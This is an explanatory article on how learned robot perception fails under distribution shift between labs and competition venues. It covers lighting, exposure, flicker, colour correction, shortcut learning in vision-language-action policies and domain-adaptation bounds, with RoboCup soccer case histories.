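# Distribution shift in robot perception between test environments and competition venues

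## Learned perception, distribution shift and how robot competitions are run

Robots that play soccer, race or fetch objects in competitions depend on learned perception, software that uses a model trained on examples to turn sensor data into objects, positions or features. Teams build and check this software in a test environment, which may be a lab, a practice field or a simulator. They then take the robot to a competition venue with its own lighting, surfaces and background. Perception that worked in the test environment can fail at the venue. A common reason is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use.

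Suppose a soccer robot's ball detector finds 98 of every 100 balls in images from the team's lab, a windowless room with even lighting. At the competition, the field is beside a glass wall, and in the afternoon a strip of sunlight falls across the turf. When the ball rolls into the sunlight, its white panels appear in the image as one bright patch. The detector still puts a box around the ball, but with a confidence of 0.4 instead of the 0.9 it gave in the lab. The robot's program ignores every box below 0.6, so the robot turns away from the ball at its feet to search for it elsewhere.

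*Rhoban Football Club* (2024) is a paper by the team that won the 2023 Kid-Size humanoid contest at RoboCup, an annual international robot competition best known for soccer. It gives a confidence threshold of 0.6 on the robot and 0.25 for its published table of detection results. If the network gave an object a hypothetical confidence of 0.4, the object would count as found in the table but as missing in a match.

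### From camera to action

Soccer robots have traditionally divided the work among separate programs, an arrangement that engineers call modular. The winners of RoboCup's adult-size humanoid league in 2025 kept part of that arrangement, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, describe each link:

1. A camera in the robot's head delivers a colour image.
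2. A detector of the YOLO family, networks that mark objects with boxes in a single pass, finds the ball, the goalposts and the crossings of the field lines.
3. A program projects the ball's place in the image onto the ground, using depth readings and the camera's estimated height and pose. The result is a position in metres relative to the robot, about 25 times a second.
4. A policy, the model or program that chooses a robot's actions from what it senses, receives this position, a yes-or-no flag for "ball detected", the place of the goal and the readings of the robot's own joints. It outputs joint positions 50 times a second.

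When the detector misses the ball, the flag changes to "no" and the position to zero. The policy also takes in the past second of observations, so a short gap in detections does little harm. Wang and colleagues tested this in simulation by deleting ball detections about one second before the kick. With gaps of up to 0.3 seconds, the robot still kicked the ball in more than 90% of trials. With longer gaps, it failed to kick in about 40% of trials, and its kicks were much less accurate. On the real robot, a gap of around 0.6 seconds was enough to make it stop chasing the ball and start turning on the spot. The policy receives the same input whether another robot hides the ball or poor light makes the detector miss it. Changes in colour and illumination did cause some missed detections in the team's trials on grass, soil and asphalt.

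Many teams filter a detector's output before the robot acts on it. *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer* (2025) describes a robot from RoboCup 2024 that checks whether a detected "ball" has plausible dimensions and then passes it to a Kalman filter, which predicts the ball's position and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) explains that B-Human, a team from Bremen, runs well over 100 components in this style. Its software keeps several hypotheses about the ball, some for a resting ball and some for a rolling one, and uses the most probable. Such filters can compensate for a few lost frames, but not for a detector that fails for as long as the ball stays in the sun.

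An end-to-end policy has no separate detector and goes from camera image to motor command inside one trained model. A prominent kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write such a policy as

π(Aₜ | oₜ), with oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ]

Here Iₜ stands for the images at time t, ℓₜ for the instruction, qₜ for the robot's joint readings, and Aₜ for a short sequence of future actions.

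Perception errors are easier to trace in the modular design of the 2025 champions' robot than in a VLA. A sunbeam can affect that robot's legs only by changing a few positions and a flag, and an engineer can read the log to see which of them went wrong. In a VLA, the changed pixels feed the whole computation, so the same sunbeam might alter an arm's path or the moment a gripper closes, with no intermediate "ball not found" result to check. Hochedel and Lalonde (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, list this lack of transparency as an open problem of the end-to-end approach. They adapted two open VLAs to an industrial arm and got promising results on recorded data but unstable behaviour on the real machine. They attribute much of the gap to the system around the model, including inconsistent image preparation. Some VLAs recover part of the modular design's transparency by keeping an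 intermediate step that engineers can inspect, such as a written subtask or a path drawn in the image.

End-to-end policies also differ a good deal from one another. Researchers compare them by rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, each scored as a success or a failure. In a shelf-restocking test under flashing coloured light, *ActiveMimic* (2026) reports that two policies had no successful rollouts and a third succeeded in 79% of its rollouts.

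### What distribution shift means

Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct answer for it, such as the label "ball" and the ball's location. The training distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair in the data the team collected. The venue distribution Q(x, y) gives the probability of each pair at the competition. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y).

The consequence for a model f follows from how one measures error. If L(f(x), y) is the penalty for answering f(x) when y is correct, the model has two average errors:

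R_P(f) = E_P[L(f(x), y)] and R_Q(f) = E_Q[L(f(x), y)]

A test on images from the lab estimates R_P, but performance in the match depends on R_Q. Learning methods assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, and Paudel (2022) points out in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift* that this assumption often fails in the real world.

Setting some images aside for testing does not solve the problem if they come from the same place as the training images. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, treats data as a mixture of domains, such as different hospitals or wildlife cameras. The overall distribution is P = Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution within domain d and q_d is that domain's share of the data. The test data may contain the same domains in other proportions, or domains that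 were absent from training. For a robot, each hall is a domain. The dataset in *Rhoban Football Club* had 1,794 images, about 80% from the team's lab and the rest from RoboCup 2022 and 2023. The team split them arbitrarily into training, evaluation and test sets, so roughly four in five of the 166 test images should be from the lab. At the next competition, the lab's share is zero and all the images come from a hall that is not in the dataset.

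The remedy for distribution shift depends on which part of the distribution changes. The distribution P(x, y) can be written as P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) is how often an image x occurs and P(y | x) is how likely each answer y is given that image.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. Images of the sunlit ball, for example, were rare or absent in the lab, but a person would still label them "ball". The shift would not affect a model that gave the right answer for every possible image, but a real network has been fitted only to its training images and extrapolates beyond them. Video compression can also cause covariate shift. The Rhoban team found that a network trained on frames from compressed video had picked up traces of the compression and did worse on the same robot's raw camera stream. The category is also an idealisation. If glare completely hides the ball's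 outline, the image no longer determines the label, so P(y | x) changes too.

When class frequencies change, each class looks the same but appears more or less often, so Q(y) ≠ P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. B-Human's *Ball and Penalty Mark Detection* describes an earlier detector that sorted small image patches into ball, penalty mark or neither. Suppose that such a classifier recognises 95% of balls and wrongly accepts 2% of other patches. If half the patches show a ball, about 98% of its "ball" reports are right. If only one patch in fifty does, because the hall is full of white shoes, bags and line crossings, the figure drops to about 49%, even though the classifier's error rates have not changed.

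The correct label for the same image can also change, so that Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). In soccer, for example, a network that learned in practice games that a red shirt marks a teammate will be wrong in any match where the opponents wear red. The software needs to receive the team colours before each game, since training on more pictures of red shirts will not help.

Teams try to widen the training distribution before they travel. Data augmentation alters training images, for instance in colour or brightness, to make them more varied. B-Human adds random noise to every training patch and randomly applies further changes, such as altered brightness or motion blur. Domain randomisation means training in simulation with randomly varied settings, so that their range covers real-world conditions. Wang and colleagues varied the weight of the ball, the friction under the feet and the delay before each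 action, and their simulated vision missed one ball in ten even at close range.

### What differs at a venue

The rules leave much of the visual scene open. The draft 2025 rule book that RoboCup (2024) issued for its Standard Platform League, in which every team played with the same model of robot, says that lighting depends on the actual venue. The following can all differ from the lab:

- The level of light. The rule book asks that most of the field never be darker than 300 lux, prefers 400, and sets no upper limit.
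- Its colour and direction. The rules want fields near or under windows where possible, so that daylight mixes with lamplight and changes through the day. Light can also vary within one field: *Addressing the non-functional requirements of computer vision systems* (2014) used a recording from RoboCup 2012 in which brightness fell off strongly from one end to the other.
- Flicker. Some lamps pulse with the mains current, which can make one frame brighter than the next.
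- Surfaces. The turf must be green and "not too dark", with no exact shade, and the lines may be tape, paint or white turf.
- Spectators and neighbouring fields. Organisers need no barrier between fields that lie at least three metres apart, so a second ball, identical to the first, may be in plain view.
- Other robots. Teams may design jerseys in any colour, and new robot models appear from year to year. When B-Human moved to a new league in 2026, the ball and the players looked different enough that the team trained a new detector.

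The last item is the robot's own camera, which can shift out of alignment if the robot falls or is knocked in transport. The image may look perfect and the detector may still work, but the projection onto the ground will be wrong. For a camera at height h and a ball at an angle θ below the horizontal, the distance is d = h / tan θ. With the camera one metre up and the ball four metres away, an error of one degree in θ changes the estimated distance by about 30 centimetres. The error shrinks to a couple of centimetres when the ball is at the robot's feet, so it affects passing and the robot's estimate of its own position on the field more than the final kick.

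### How a competition runs

In 2026 RoboCup held its humanoid soccer contest in Incheon, South Korea, in a new Humanoid Soccer League formed from the Standard Platform League and the older Humanoid League. RoboCup's *Final Newsletter before the Competition* (2026) listed two set-up days for teams to get to know the hall and prepare their robots, followed by four days of matches. Robots were also inspected during the set-up days, and a team that significantly modified a robot during the event had to have it inspected again. Teams could enter from 7 am to 11 pm but visitors only from 10 am to 5 pm, so a team that tuned its vision late at night did so without spectators behind the goal.

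Teams had less time on the field than in the hall. RoboCup let a team reserve a whole field for 15 minutes or half a field for two 15-minute slots, and hold no more than two future bookings at once. In these sessions a team can adjust exposure and colour balance, check camera alignment and record images for retraining. *RoboCup 2019 AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (Rodriguez, Farazi and Ficht, 2019) describes a tool that used the existing network to help label new images. The team needed this tool to gather as many samples as possible from the competition itself. Conditions are hard to predict. The same team had prepared its vision for direct sunlight, but every game in its class took place under artificial light.

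Some robots arrive even later than the images. At the 2026 event, the manufacturer Booster lent robots to teams that were short of players, which could collect them from about half an hour before a game. A team may never have calibrated a borrowed robot's camera.

Under the 2025 draft rules, a match has two ten-minute halves, and robots may run an automatic calibration before the start. After the referee calls "Standby", no human intervention is allowed until a timeout or the ten-minute break, when teams may change robots or load a different program. A badly chosen camera exposure can therefore ruin a whole half, but the team can still fix it for later play.

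A competition run in this way tests generalisation, meaning how well a model works on data unlike its training data, although nobody planned it as an experiment. It is a useful test because the team did not choose the hall. But teams keep adapting, so a match on the last day is weaker evidence about performance in unfamiliar conditions than one on the first. The final score also depends on walking, tactics and the quality of the opponent as well as perception. B-Human won every soccer event it entered in 2026 with its newly trained detector, so the detector was evidently good enough, but how much accuracy it lost, if any, between Bremen and Incheon cannot be determined from the scores. Even for the robots' estimates of their own position, Hasselbring and colleagues had no systematic measurement against an external tracking system. They compared recorded data with match videos and estimated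 that the typical error was below about ten centimetres.

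## How a change of light alters what a camera-based network reports

A detector or policy receives only the numbers that a camera makes out of light. When the lighting changes, those numbers change, even if the ball, the turf and the robot stay the same. Each pixel of a colour camera sits behind a red, green or blue filter and adds up the light that comes through. Rota, Cogo and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminant-Adaptive 3D Lookup Tables for Camera Color Correction*, model the response of colour channel k as

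ρ_k = ∫ E(λ) · r(λ) · S_k(λ) dλ, with k = red, green or blue

Here λ is the wavelength and E(λ) is how much light of that wavelength falls on the surface. The reflectance r(λ) is the fraction the surface reflects, and S_k(λ) is the sensitivity of channel k at that wavelength. The integral adds the product over all visible wavelengths.

A pixel value depends on the ball's reflectance r(λ), the hall's light E(λ) and the camera's sensitivity S_k(λ), so the same ball produces different pixel values under the venue's lighting. The pixel records only the combined effect of the three. A grey ball in strong light and a white ball in weak light can therefore give the same value, and no calculation on that pixel alone can tell them apart.

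In *RoboLight*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) filmed a robot arm repeating the same movements in a closed box with eight programmable lamps. Because light from several lamps adds up, they could add weighted images from two lighting conditions to produce images of mixtures they had never filmed. The method works only on the sensor's raw data, where values are proportional to light. Converting that data to an ordinary 8-bit image compresses the scale and destroys information. In the box, an object could also almost vanish when the lamp matched its colour, since a white table and a red cube both reflect mostly red light under a red lamp.

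For shiny surfaces, the reflection model in *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) adds a second term, m · ∫ E(λ) S_k(λ) dλ, where m depends on the angles between lamp, surface and camera. This term doesn't include the reflectance r(λ), so glare has the colour of the lamp, not the object. A glossy orange ball under a white lamp has a white spot on it, and the spot moves as the robot walks. Shadows change E(λ) by removing the direct light and leaving only light from the walls or the sky, which often has a different colour. They also create sharp edges on the turf where there is no object.

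### What the camera does to the image

The camera's raw response grows with exposure time and with gain, the amplification of the signal. The camera stores the result on a limited scale, usually from 0 to 255. If a ball's white panel would come out at 300 and the field line behind it at 270, the camera stores both as 255, which is called clipping, and the edge between them is lost. Darkening the image afterwards does not bring the edge back.

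Most cameras set exposure automatically, usually aiming for a mean pixel value of around 50% of the scale. *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk* (2025) points out that this target may not suit robot vision, but automatic exposure works well when the whole room gets darker. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) cut the light on a robot arm's workspace from 519 to 45 lux. Images from the front camera became only 3% darker, and those from the wrist camera became 19% darker. Automatic exposure probably explains why the images darkened so little, although Cowling did not repeat the test with exposure locked.

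Automatic exposure works badly when only part of the view is bright. Suppose the camera adjusts exposure to keep the mean pixel value at 128, and a window fills 40% of the image at the maximum value of 255. The window alone contributes 102 to the mean, so the other 60% of the image has to average (128 − 102) / 0.6, or about 43, instead of the 128 it would average without the window. The turf and the ball therefore appear much darker in the image, although nothing on the field has changed.

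In a dim hall, the camera can raise the gain, which amplifies noise along with the signal, or it can expose for longer. *AdaptiveAE* (2025), a study of exposure control, notes that a longer exposure gives a cleaner signal in dark areas but blurs whatever moves. If a camera has a focal length of 400 pixels, an object one metre wide and one metre away appears 400 pixels wide. A ball 15 cm across and two metres away appears 30 pixels wide. If the ball rolls across the view at 3 m/s, it moves 400 × 3 / 2 = 600 pixels per second, so it smears over 12 pixels with an exposure of 20 milliseconds and about one pixel with 2 milliseconds. The best setting therefore depends on the scene. The controller in *JOCA* (2025), designed for object detection, lowers the gain when noise is high and shortens the exposure when there is more motion.

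Flickering lamps make short exposures risky. Many lamps on 50 Hz mains brighten and dim 100 times a second, and most cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the image one after another. Some rows catch the lamp at its brightest and others near its dimmest, so dark bands cross the picture. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BurstDeflicker*, give the lamp's contribution to row y, for one common type of lamp, as

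L(y) = A · |cos(2π f y / f_row + φ)|

where A is the peak brightness, f the mains frequency, f_row the number of rows the camera reads per second, and φ the point in the cycle at which the frame begins. A camera that reads 480 rows in a thirtieth of a second has f_row = 14,400. The pattern then repeats every 144 rows, which puts about three dark bands in each frame. Each new frame starts a third of a flicker cycle later than the last, so the bands move, and a ball can be bright in one frame and dark in the next.

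Daylight makes the bands weaker. If the daylight is k times as strong as the lamp's average, the darkest rows keep k / (k + 1) of their normal brightness in this model. On a sunny afternoon, with k = 3, they lose a quarter of that brightness. In the evening, k is close to zero and they go nearly black. An exposure that covers whole flicker cycles removes the bands, but the shortest such exposure on 50 Hz mains is 10 milliseconds, during which the rolling ball smears over 6 pixels.

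### An orange ball under warm and cool lamps

For many years, soccer robots found the ball by its colour. A program converted each pixel to a hue, an angle on the colour circle (red is 0°, yellow 60° and green 120°), and labelled the pixel "ball" if its hue lay in a fixed range.

Suppose an orange ball reflects 80% of red light, 35% of green and 10% of blue. If each camera channel is simplified to respond to only one wavelength, the integral becomes a single multiplication. When red is the strongest channel and blue the weakest, the hue is 60° × (green − blue) / (red − blue).

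| Lamp (red, green, blue) | Pixel (red, green, blue) | Hue | In the range 5° to 25°? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm (1.0, 0.7, 0.4) | (0.80, 0.245, 0.04) | 16° | Yes |
| Cool (0.7, 1.0, 1.2) | (0.56, 0.35, 0.12) | 31° | No |

A team that set its color range under the warm lamp would fail to detect the ball under the cool one. A wider range would help detect the ball but would also match more of the yellow and brown objects in the hall.

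White balance is meant to prevent this. The camera estimates the colour of the lamp and divides each channel by the value a white surface would have under it. This works perfectly in the example, because dividing by the lamp gives (0.80, 0.35, 0.10) both times. Rota and colleagues explain that with a real camera, the division guarantees correct results only for white and greys. This is because each channel covers many wavelengths. Suppose the ball reflects 50% of light at 600 nanometres and 90% at 650, and the red channel is equally sensitive to both. After white balance, a lamp with equal power at the two wavelengths gives a red value of 0.7 and an LED that shines only at 600 gives 0.5, even though a white sheet looks the same under both.

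After white balance, many cameras apply a second color correction, interpolated between a calibration for tungsten bulbs and one for daylight. LED spectra have narrow peaks and can differ greatly from anything in that range, so the correction may suit them poorly. The camera also applies the same correction to the whole image, so if half the field is in sun and half is under lamps, the colors will be wrong in at least part of the image.

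In *Playing Robot Soccer under Natural Light*, Mayer, Utz and Kraetzschmar measured the effect on real soccer images around the time of RoboCup 2003, using the same carpet, goals and balls throughout. In a glass-walled hall in Munich, the ball's mean hue was 4° in the evening under fluorescent lamps and 352° at midday. The shift is only 12°, but it crosses zero, so a range such as 0° to 15° would miss the midday hue. The hue also shifted in the opposite direction from the worked example. The hall had dyed windows, and at midday the ball's blue value was higher than its green. The carpet's hue changed much more, from 151° to 193°. When a cloud covered the sun, the carpet's average colour changed enough within 14 minutes for a fixed calibration to leave large parts of the floor unclassified. Mayer and colleagues concluded that no single set of colour ranges could work under such different lighting,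 because ranges wide enough to cover every condition would cause too many errors in any one of them.

### Why a trained network can fail too

A trained detector's output depends on pixel values, even though it has no hand-written colour range. Its early layers respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, which shrink as the image darkens. On Cowling's wrist camera, a standard measure of edge sharpness fell by 34% in low light. The images were 19% darker, and because the measure grows with the square of brightness, dimming alone accounts for the fall.

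A much simplified detector shows how a change of light can make a robot miss a ball. Let a be the strength of the ball-like pattern in the image, with a = 1 in the lab, and let the detector's confidence be 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 6a − 3.8. The confidence is 0.90 in the lab. If glare weakens the pattern to a = 0.57, the confidence falls to 0.41, and a robot that requires at least 0.6 to accept a detection misses the ball. A real robot's performance can drop just as sharply. *Spatially Visual Perception for End-to-End Robotic Learning* (Davies, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a cup-stacking policy trained at a camera exposure setting of 120 succeeded in 97% of trials at a setting of 100 and in none at 80.

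Networks also learn cues that happened to coincide with the right answer in training. Suppose a team records the ball on sunny afternoons and the empty field at night. In these images, bright turf predicts a ball. A network that relies on this cue will do well on every image from those sessions. At a competition, it will report balls that aren't there if the hall is bright and miss real ones if the hall is dark.

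Researchers call this shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) divide the factors that determine an image into relevant factors u, such as an object's position, and irrelevant factors v, such as background or viewpoint. A shortcut becomes possible when u and v are dependent in the training data, that is, p(u, v) ≠ p(u) p(v).

One experiment used a real arm controlled by π0, a widely used vision-language-action (VLA) model. All the training examples of one task were filmed from one camera position, and all the examples of a second task from another. When the robot was asked to do one task with the camera in the other task's position, it often did the other task instead, and its success rate was 0.2. After examples of a third task, filmed from both positions, were added to the training data, the robot stopped swapping tasks and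 its success rate rose to 0.75.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, found the same pattern in simulation. When they swapped the views, their basic VLA never completed the assigned task but often completed the task paired with that view in training. It could evidently still act from the view, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the failure.

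Both experiments changed the viewpoint, not the lighting. A test with books in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) is closer to a change of venue. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training data, each motion occurred more often with one background colour. The researchers tested the robot against a white background, which had mostly appeared with horizontal pulling. They traced failures to the training examples that paired white backgrounds with that motion. After they rebalanced the data, the policy succeeded in 84% of trials.

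More varied data does not always remove a shortcut. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, one model's success rate on new combinations fell to zero. Their theory explains why. If two equally large recording sessions have no task and no lighting in common, the lighting always identifies the session, so lighting and task share exactly one bit of information, however varied each session is. Their measure of the shortcut divides this bit by the average variety of the two factors, which gives 4 / (C + 4), where C is the total variety within the sessions, also in bits. Extra variety lowers the ratio but does not remove the shared bit. To remove it, the team has to record the same tasks under the same range of lighting in both sessions.

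### A bound on the error at the venue

How much worse can a model get when it moves from one place to another? The best-known theoretical answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model h that gives yes-or-no answers, they proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

S is the source, here the lab, and T is the target, here the venue. ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of model h in the lab and at the venue. Any two models of the same type as h disagree at some rate in the lab and at some rate at the venue. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest difference between those two rates across all such pairs. The last term, λ, is the sum of the lab and venue errors of h*, the single model for which that sum is lowest.

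The proof takes three steps:

1. At the venue, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus as often as h and h* disagree.
2. They disagree at the venue at most ½ d more often than in the lab, by the definition of d.
3. In the lab, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time.

Adding these up gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the two errors of h*. Covariate shift affects the bound through d. If glare hides the ball completely, no model can do well at the venue, so λ is large and more training in the lab will not help.

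Suppose the lab error is 2%, λ is 3%, and the most sensitive pair of models disagrees on 1% of lab images and 21% of venue images. The bound is 2 + (21 − 1) + 3 = 25%, but the true error could be 25% or 2%.

In practice, a team can seldom compute even this bound. Finding λ requires labelled images from the venue, and with those the team could measure its detector's error directly. Finding d requires a search through all pairs of networks, which is infeasible, and a partial search gives a value too low to guarantee anything. Large networks are also so flexible that some pair will probably agree on nearly every lab image and disagree on nearly every venue image, just because one of them responds to the new carpet. Then ½ d is close to 1, and the bound allows an error of 100% even for a detector that works well.

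Later work has not removed the difficulty. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, surveyed 25 such bounds and computed four of the most promising, adapting two of them to neural networks. They deliberately chose two easy image tasks, handwritten digits and X-rays. In their basic form, all four bounds came out above 100%. Some became informative after they used part of the training data to choose a better starting point for the calculation. But the tasks met a condition called overlap, which requires that every image that can appear in the new place had some chance of appearing in training. A hall with a different floor and different walls probably doesn't meet that condition. *ODD* (2025), on estimating performance under distribution shift, likewise notes that the divergence is hard to estimate,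 so theoretical bounds rarely give a model's performance in a new place.

### From pixels to metres

A detector can find the right object and still mislead the robot. In drone racing, the aircraft flies through a series of gates and can estimate its distance to each one from the gate's width in the image:

distance = focal length × real width / width in the image

With a focal length of 400 pixels, a gate 1.5 m wide appears 30 pixels wide at 20 m. If glare along its edges makes it look 32 pixels wide, the estimated distance becomes 400 × 1.5 / 32 = 18.75 m, which is 1.25 m too short. At 15 m/s, a drone that times its turn by this estimate starts turning about a twelfth of a second early.

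The extra pixels affect the estimated direction to the gate much less. If both are on the same side, the gate's centre moves by one pixel, which is 5 cm at that distance. The distance error also shrinks quickly as the drone approaches. At 5 m the gate is 120 pixels wide, and two extra pixels change the distance estimate by only about 8 cm.

Filtering over time reduces random errors. If the errors in different frames are independent, the average of 25 frames has a fifth of the typical error of a single frame. But glare from a fixed lamp can make the detected gate too wide in frame after frame, and averaging doesn't remove an error that is always in the same direction.

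### Errors in a closed loop

On a moving robot, each action affects the next image. This can correct mistakes, as when a drone flies closer and gets a better estimate, but it can also make them worse. For example, a soccer robot that fails to detect the ball turns to search for it and may end up facing a window. The camera then lowers its exposure, which makes the turf look dark. When the robot turns back, the ball is harder to detect until the exposure recovers.

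A rough calculation shows how much a robot's performance depends on recovering from mistakes. If a policy makes 500 decisions in a run, with a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each one, and recovers at once from every mistake, it makes half a bad decision per run on average. If instead the first mistake takes it into situations it never saw in training, and every decision after that is wrong, the average rises to about 107. The chance of at least one mistake in a run is 39%, and it rises to 92% if the light at the venue raises the risk per decision to 0.5%. Real robots fall somewhere between immediate recovery and no recovery, depending on whether they can get the object back into view.

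A high score on held-out images from the lab is weak evidence of how a detector will perform at a venue. These images usually come from runs that went well or from a person steering the robot, so they include few of the views a robot gets after a mistake. They also contain the same accidental cues as the training images, so a detector that relies on the ball's shape and one that relies on bright turf can both score 98%. A bigger test set only makes the estimate of the lab error rate more precise. With 1,000 independent images, an estimated error rate of 2% is accurate to about 0.9 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 to about 0.3. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so the real precision is lower.

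Images can differ even at the same light level. For the normal-light half of the experiment, Cowling set the room to about 500 lux, the level in the training recordings. The front camera's images were still warmer than those recordings and 47% more saturated.

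## Case reports from robot soccer

In the early 2000s, RoboCup controlled the light over its soccer fields because the robots recognised almost everything by colour. According to Mayer and colleagues, the Middle Size League, in which wheeled robots play, required 800 to 1,200 lux in 2003 and kept its lighting constant throughout a tournament. Behnke's *RoboCupSoccer Humanoid League Rules and Setup* (2006) set stricter rules for humanoid robots, specifying white artificial light of 600 to 1,200 lux that varied by no more than 300 lux across the field. Under the F180 Technical Committee's *Laws of the F180 League 2006* (2006), Small Size League organisers aimed for diffuse light of about 500 lux or more and, from 2004 onwards, used no special lighting equipment.

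The objects on the field had fixed colours too. In the 2006 humanoid contest, the ball was orange, one goal was yellow and the other blue, and poles in both colours marked the corners. The robots had to be mostly black and wore magenta or cyan markers to show their team.

Each team calibrated its colours in the hall. A member of Mayer's team looked at images from the field and set lower and upper limits on hue, saturation and brightness for each relevant colour. Each colour's limits formed a box in colour space, and the software ignored any pixel that fell in none of the boxes. Under constant lighting, a team could do this once per tournament with reasonable effort, although a camera flash could still disrupt the result.

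Calibrating the cameras at a new venue could take much of the set-up time. A blogger from Bowdoin, an American college with a RoboCup team, wrote that it usually took a day or two. The team changed white balance and exposure several times before the robots could see well. The ball then appeared slightly further away than before, so the team also had to adjust the ball-chasing program.

### Daylight in Munich and Ulm

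By 2003, the Middle Size League was discussing whether it could hold competitions in daylight. Some teams had tried it at fairs and exhibition games, and the problems had not seemed too bad. Mayer and colleagues wanted firmer evidence, so besides the evening and midday images from the glass-walled hall in Munich, they collected images on a sunny day in their lab in Ulm, which had windows along one side. They would have preferred to photograph identical scenes under different light, but they could not control the weather or make a moving robot repeat its views exactly.

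For each condition, they calibrated the colour boxes by hand, used them to sort the pixels of more than a hundred images, and calculated the average and spread of each colour. To check that the result was not caused by their calibration, they also outlined objects by hand and repeated the calculation. The two methods agreed closely, to within one degree for the carpet's average hue at midday.

Daylight shifted the average colours and also increased their spread. The standard deviation of the carpet's saturation rose from 7 in the evening to 18 at midday, so the boxes had to be larger and lay closer together. The yellow goal's hue ranged from 44° to 78° across the three conditions, while the blue goal's stayed between 206° and 218°.

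In Ulm, a side panel kept daylight off the back of the yellow goal. The goal's average brightness was 85, compared with 181 in Munich in the evening, and the robot found it only from closer up. The team could not simply extend the colour limits to darker shades, because parts of the background already counted as blue. In Munich, the dyed windows brought the cyan of a robot's marker closer to the white of the wall behind it. The RGB distance between the two colours fell from 56 under lamps to 33 in daylight, and the team found no calibration that reliably separated the markers from other objects.

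The study is good evidence that daylight can make a colour table fail, even one that a team has calibrated in the same hall on the same day. It provides little evidence of how much this affects the score, because Mayer and colleagues analysed stored images and not match results. Their warning of "dramatic effects on game performance" was therefore a forecast. The Munich hall was also unusual because it had dyed windows. For future robots, they recommended automatic calibration on site, methods that keep colours stable under changing light, and features other than colour.

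### How the rules changed

RoboCup changes its rules every year to bring the games closer to human soccer. Between 2015 and 2017, its Standard Platform League dropped the coloured goals, the orange ball and even lighting. The table draws on RoboCup's list of changes for 2015, its rule books for 2016 and 2017, and its humanoid rules (RoboCup, 2024).

| Year | League | Light | Ball, goals and jerseys |
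|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Standard Platform | Sun through a window or a failed bulb no longer a reason to delay a game | White goals instead of yellow; teams may design their own jerseys |
| 2016 | Standard Platform | Even light, normally from ceiling lamps only; daylight in a separate Outdoor Competition | Black and white ball; fewer restrictions on jerseys |
| 2017 | Standard Platform | Fields near or under windows where possible; uneven light allowed | As in 2016 |
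| 2024 | Humanoid | Like either artificial or natural light | White goals |

The 2016 Outdoor Competition was a trial of the new conditions. Eight teams played their first round on artificial grass instead of carpet, in a glass pavilion whose frame cast shadows. A year later, RoboCup dropped the separate contest and added daylight to the rules for all fields in the league.

The 2017 rules also aimed to keep the brightest patch of the field less than ten times as bright as the darkest. If turf reflects a fifth as much light as a white line, and a camera with a linear scale stores a line in the brightest patch as 200, it stores the turf beside that line as 40. In a patch with a tenth of the light, it stores a line as 20. That is darker than the turf in the brightest patch, so no single brightness threshold can separate lines from turf. The 2006 humanoid rules allowed the brightest part of the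 field to be at most 1.5 times as bright as the darkest, so the darker line would have been stored as about 133, still brighter than the turf at 40.

People near the field can change the light too. RoboCup's draft rules for 2025 let the technical committee mark out a zone where nobody may stand and nothing may block the light.

### From colour tables to trained detectors

The new ball made a search by colour almost useless. The lines, the goals and the NAO, the league's standard robot, were white as well, and the NAO has several round plastic parts. Röfer, Laue and Richter-Klug, in *B-Human 2016*, describe how their team's software found the ball instead:

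1. It searched the image for gaps in the green that were large enough and contained enough white.
2. Around each gap, it looked for the outline of a ball of the right size and calculated a response, a number for how well the image matched.
3. It dropped candidates whose response was below a threshold. The threshold was higher where there was little green around the candidate, since such a candidate was more likely to be part of a robot.
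4. It compared the black and white pattern inside the outline with a table of the patterns that the official ball can show. A candidate with green all round it and a high enough response skipped this check.

None of these steps used a trained network, but poor light still caused errors. One of the indoor fields at RoboCup 2016 was rather dark, and the robots could detect the ball there only if the software accepted lower responses. This led to more false detections, particularly in the feet of other robots, which are also surrounded by a lot of green. B-Human had had no false detections in most games with the orange ball but could not avoid several per game with the new one, so it required more than one detection in the same area before a robot acted.

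SPQR, a team from Rome, used a trained ball detector at the German Open in 2017. Bloisi, Del Duchetto and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning for Realistic Ball Detection in RoboCup SPL*, trained it on 2,728 samples with a ball and 16,000 without. The detector needs no colour calibration. It applies a series of simple tests to each part of a grey image and rejects any part as soon as it fails one. Bloisi and colleagues include pictures of it finding the ball in the same room under bright and dim light with unchanged camera settings, but they report no detection rates. Other robots still caused false detections, and the software applied a stricter threshold wherever it saw an obstacle.

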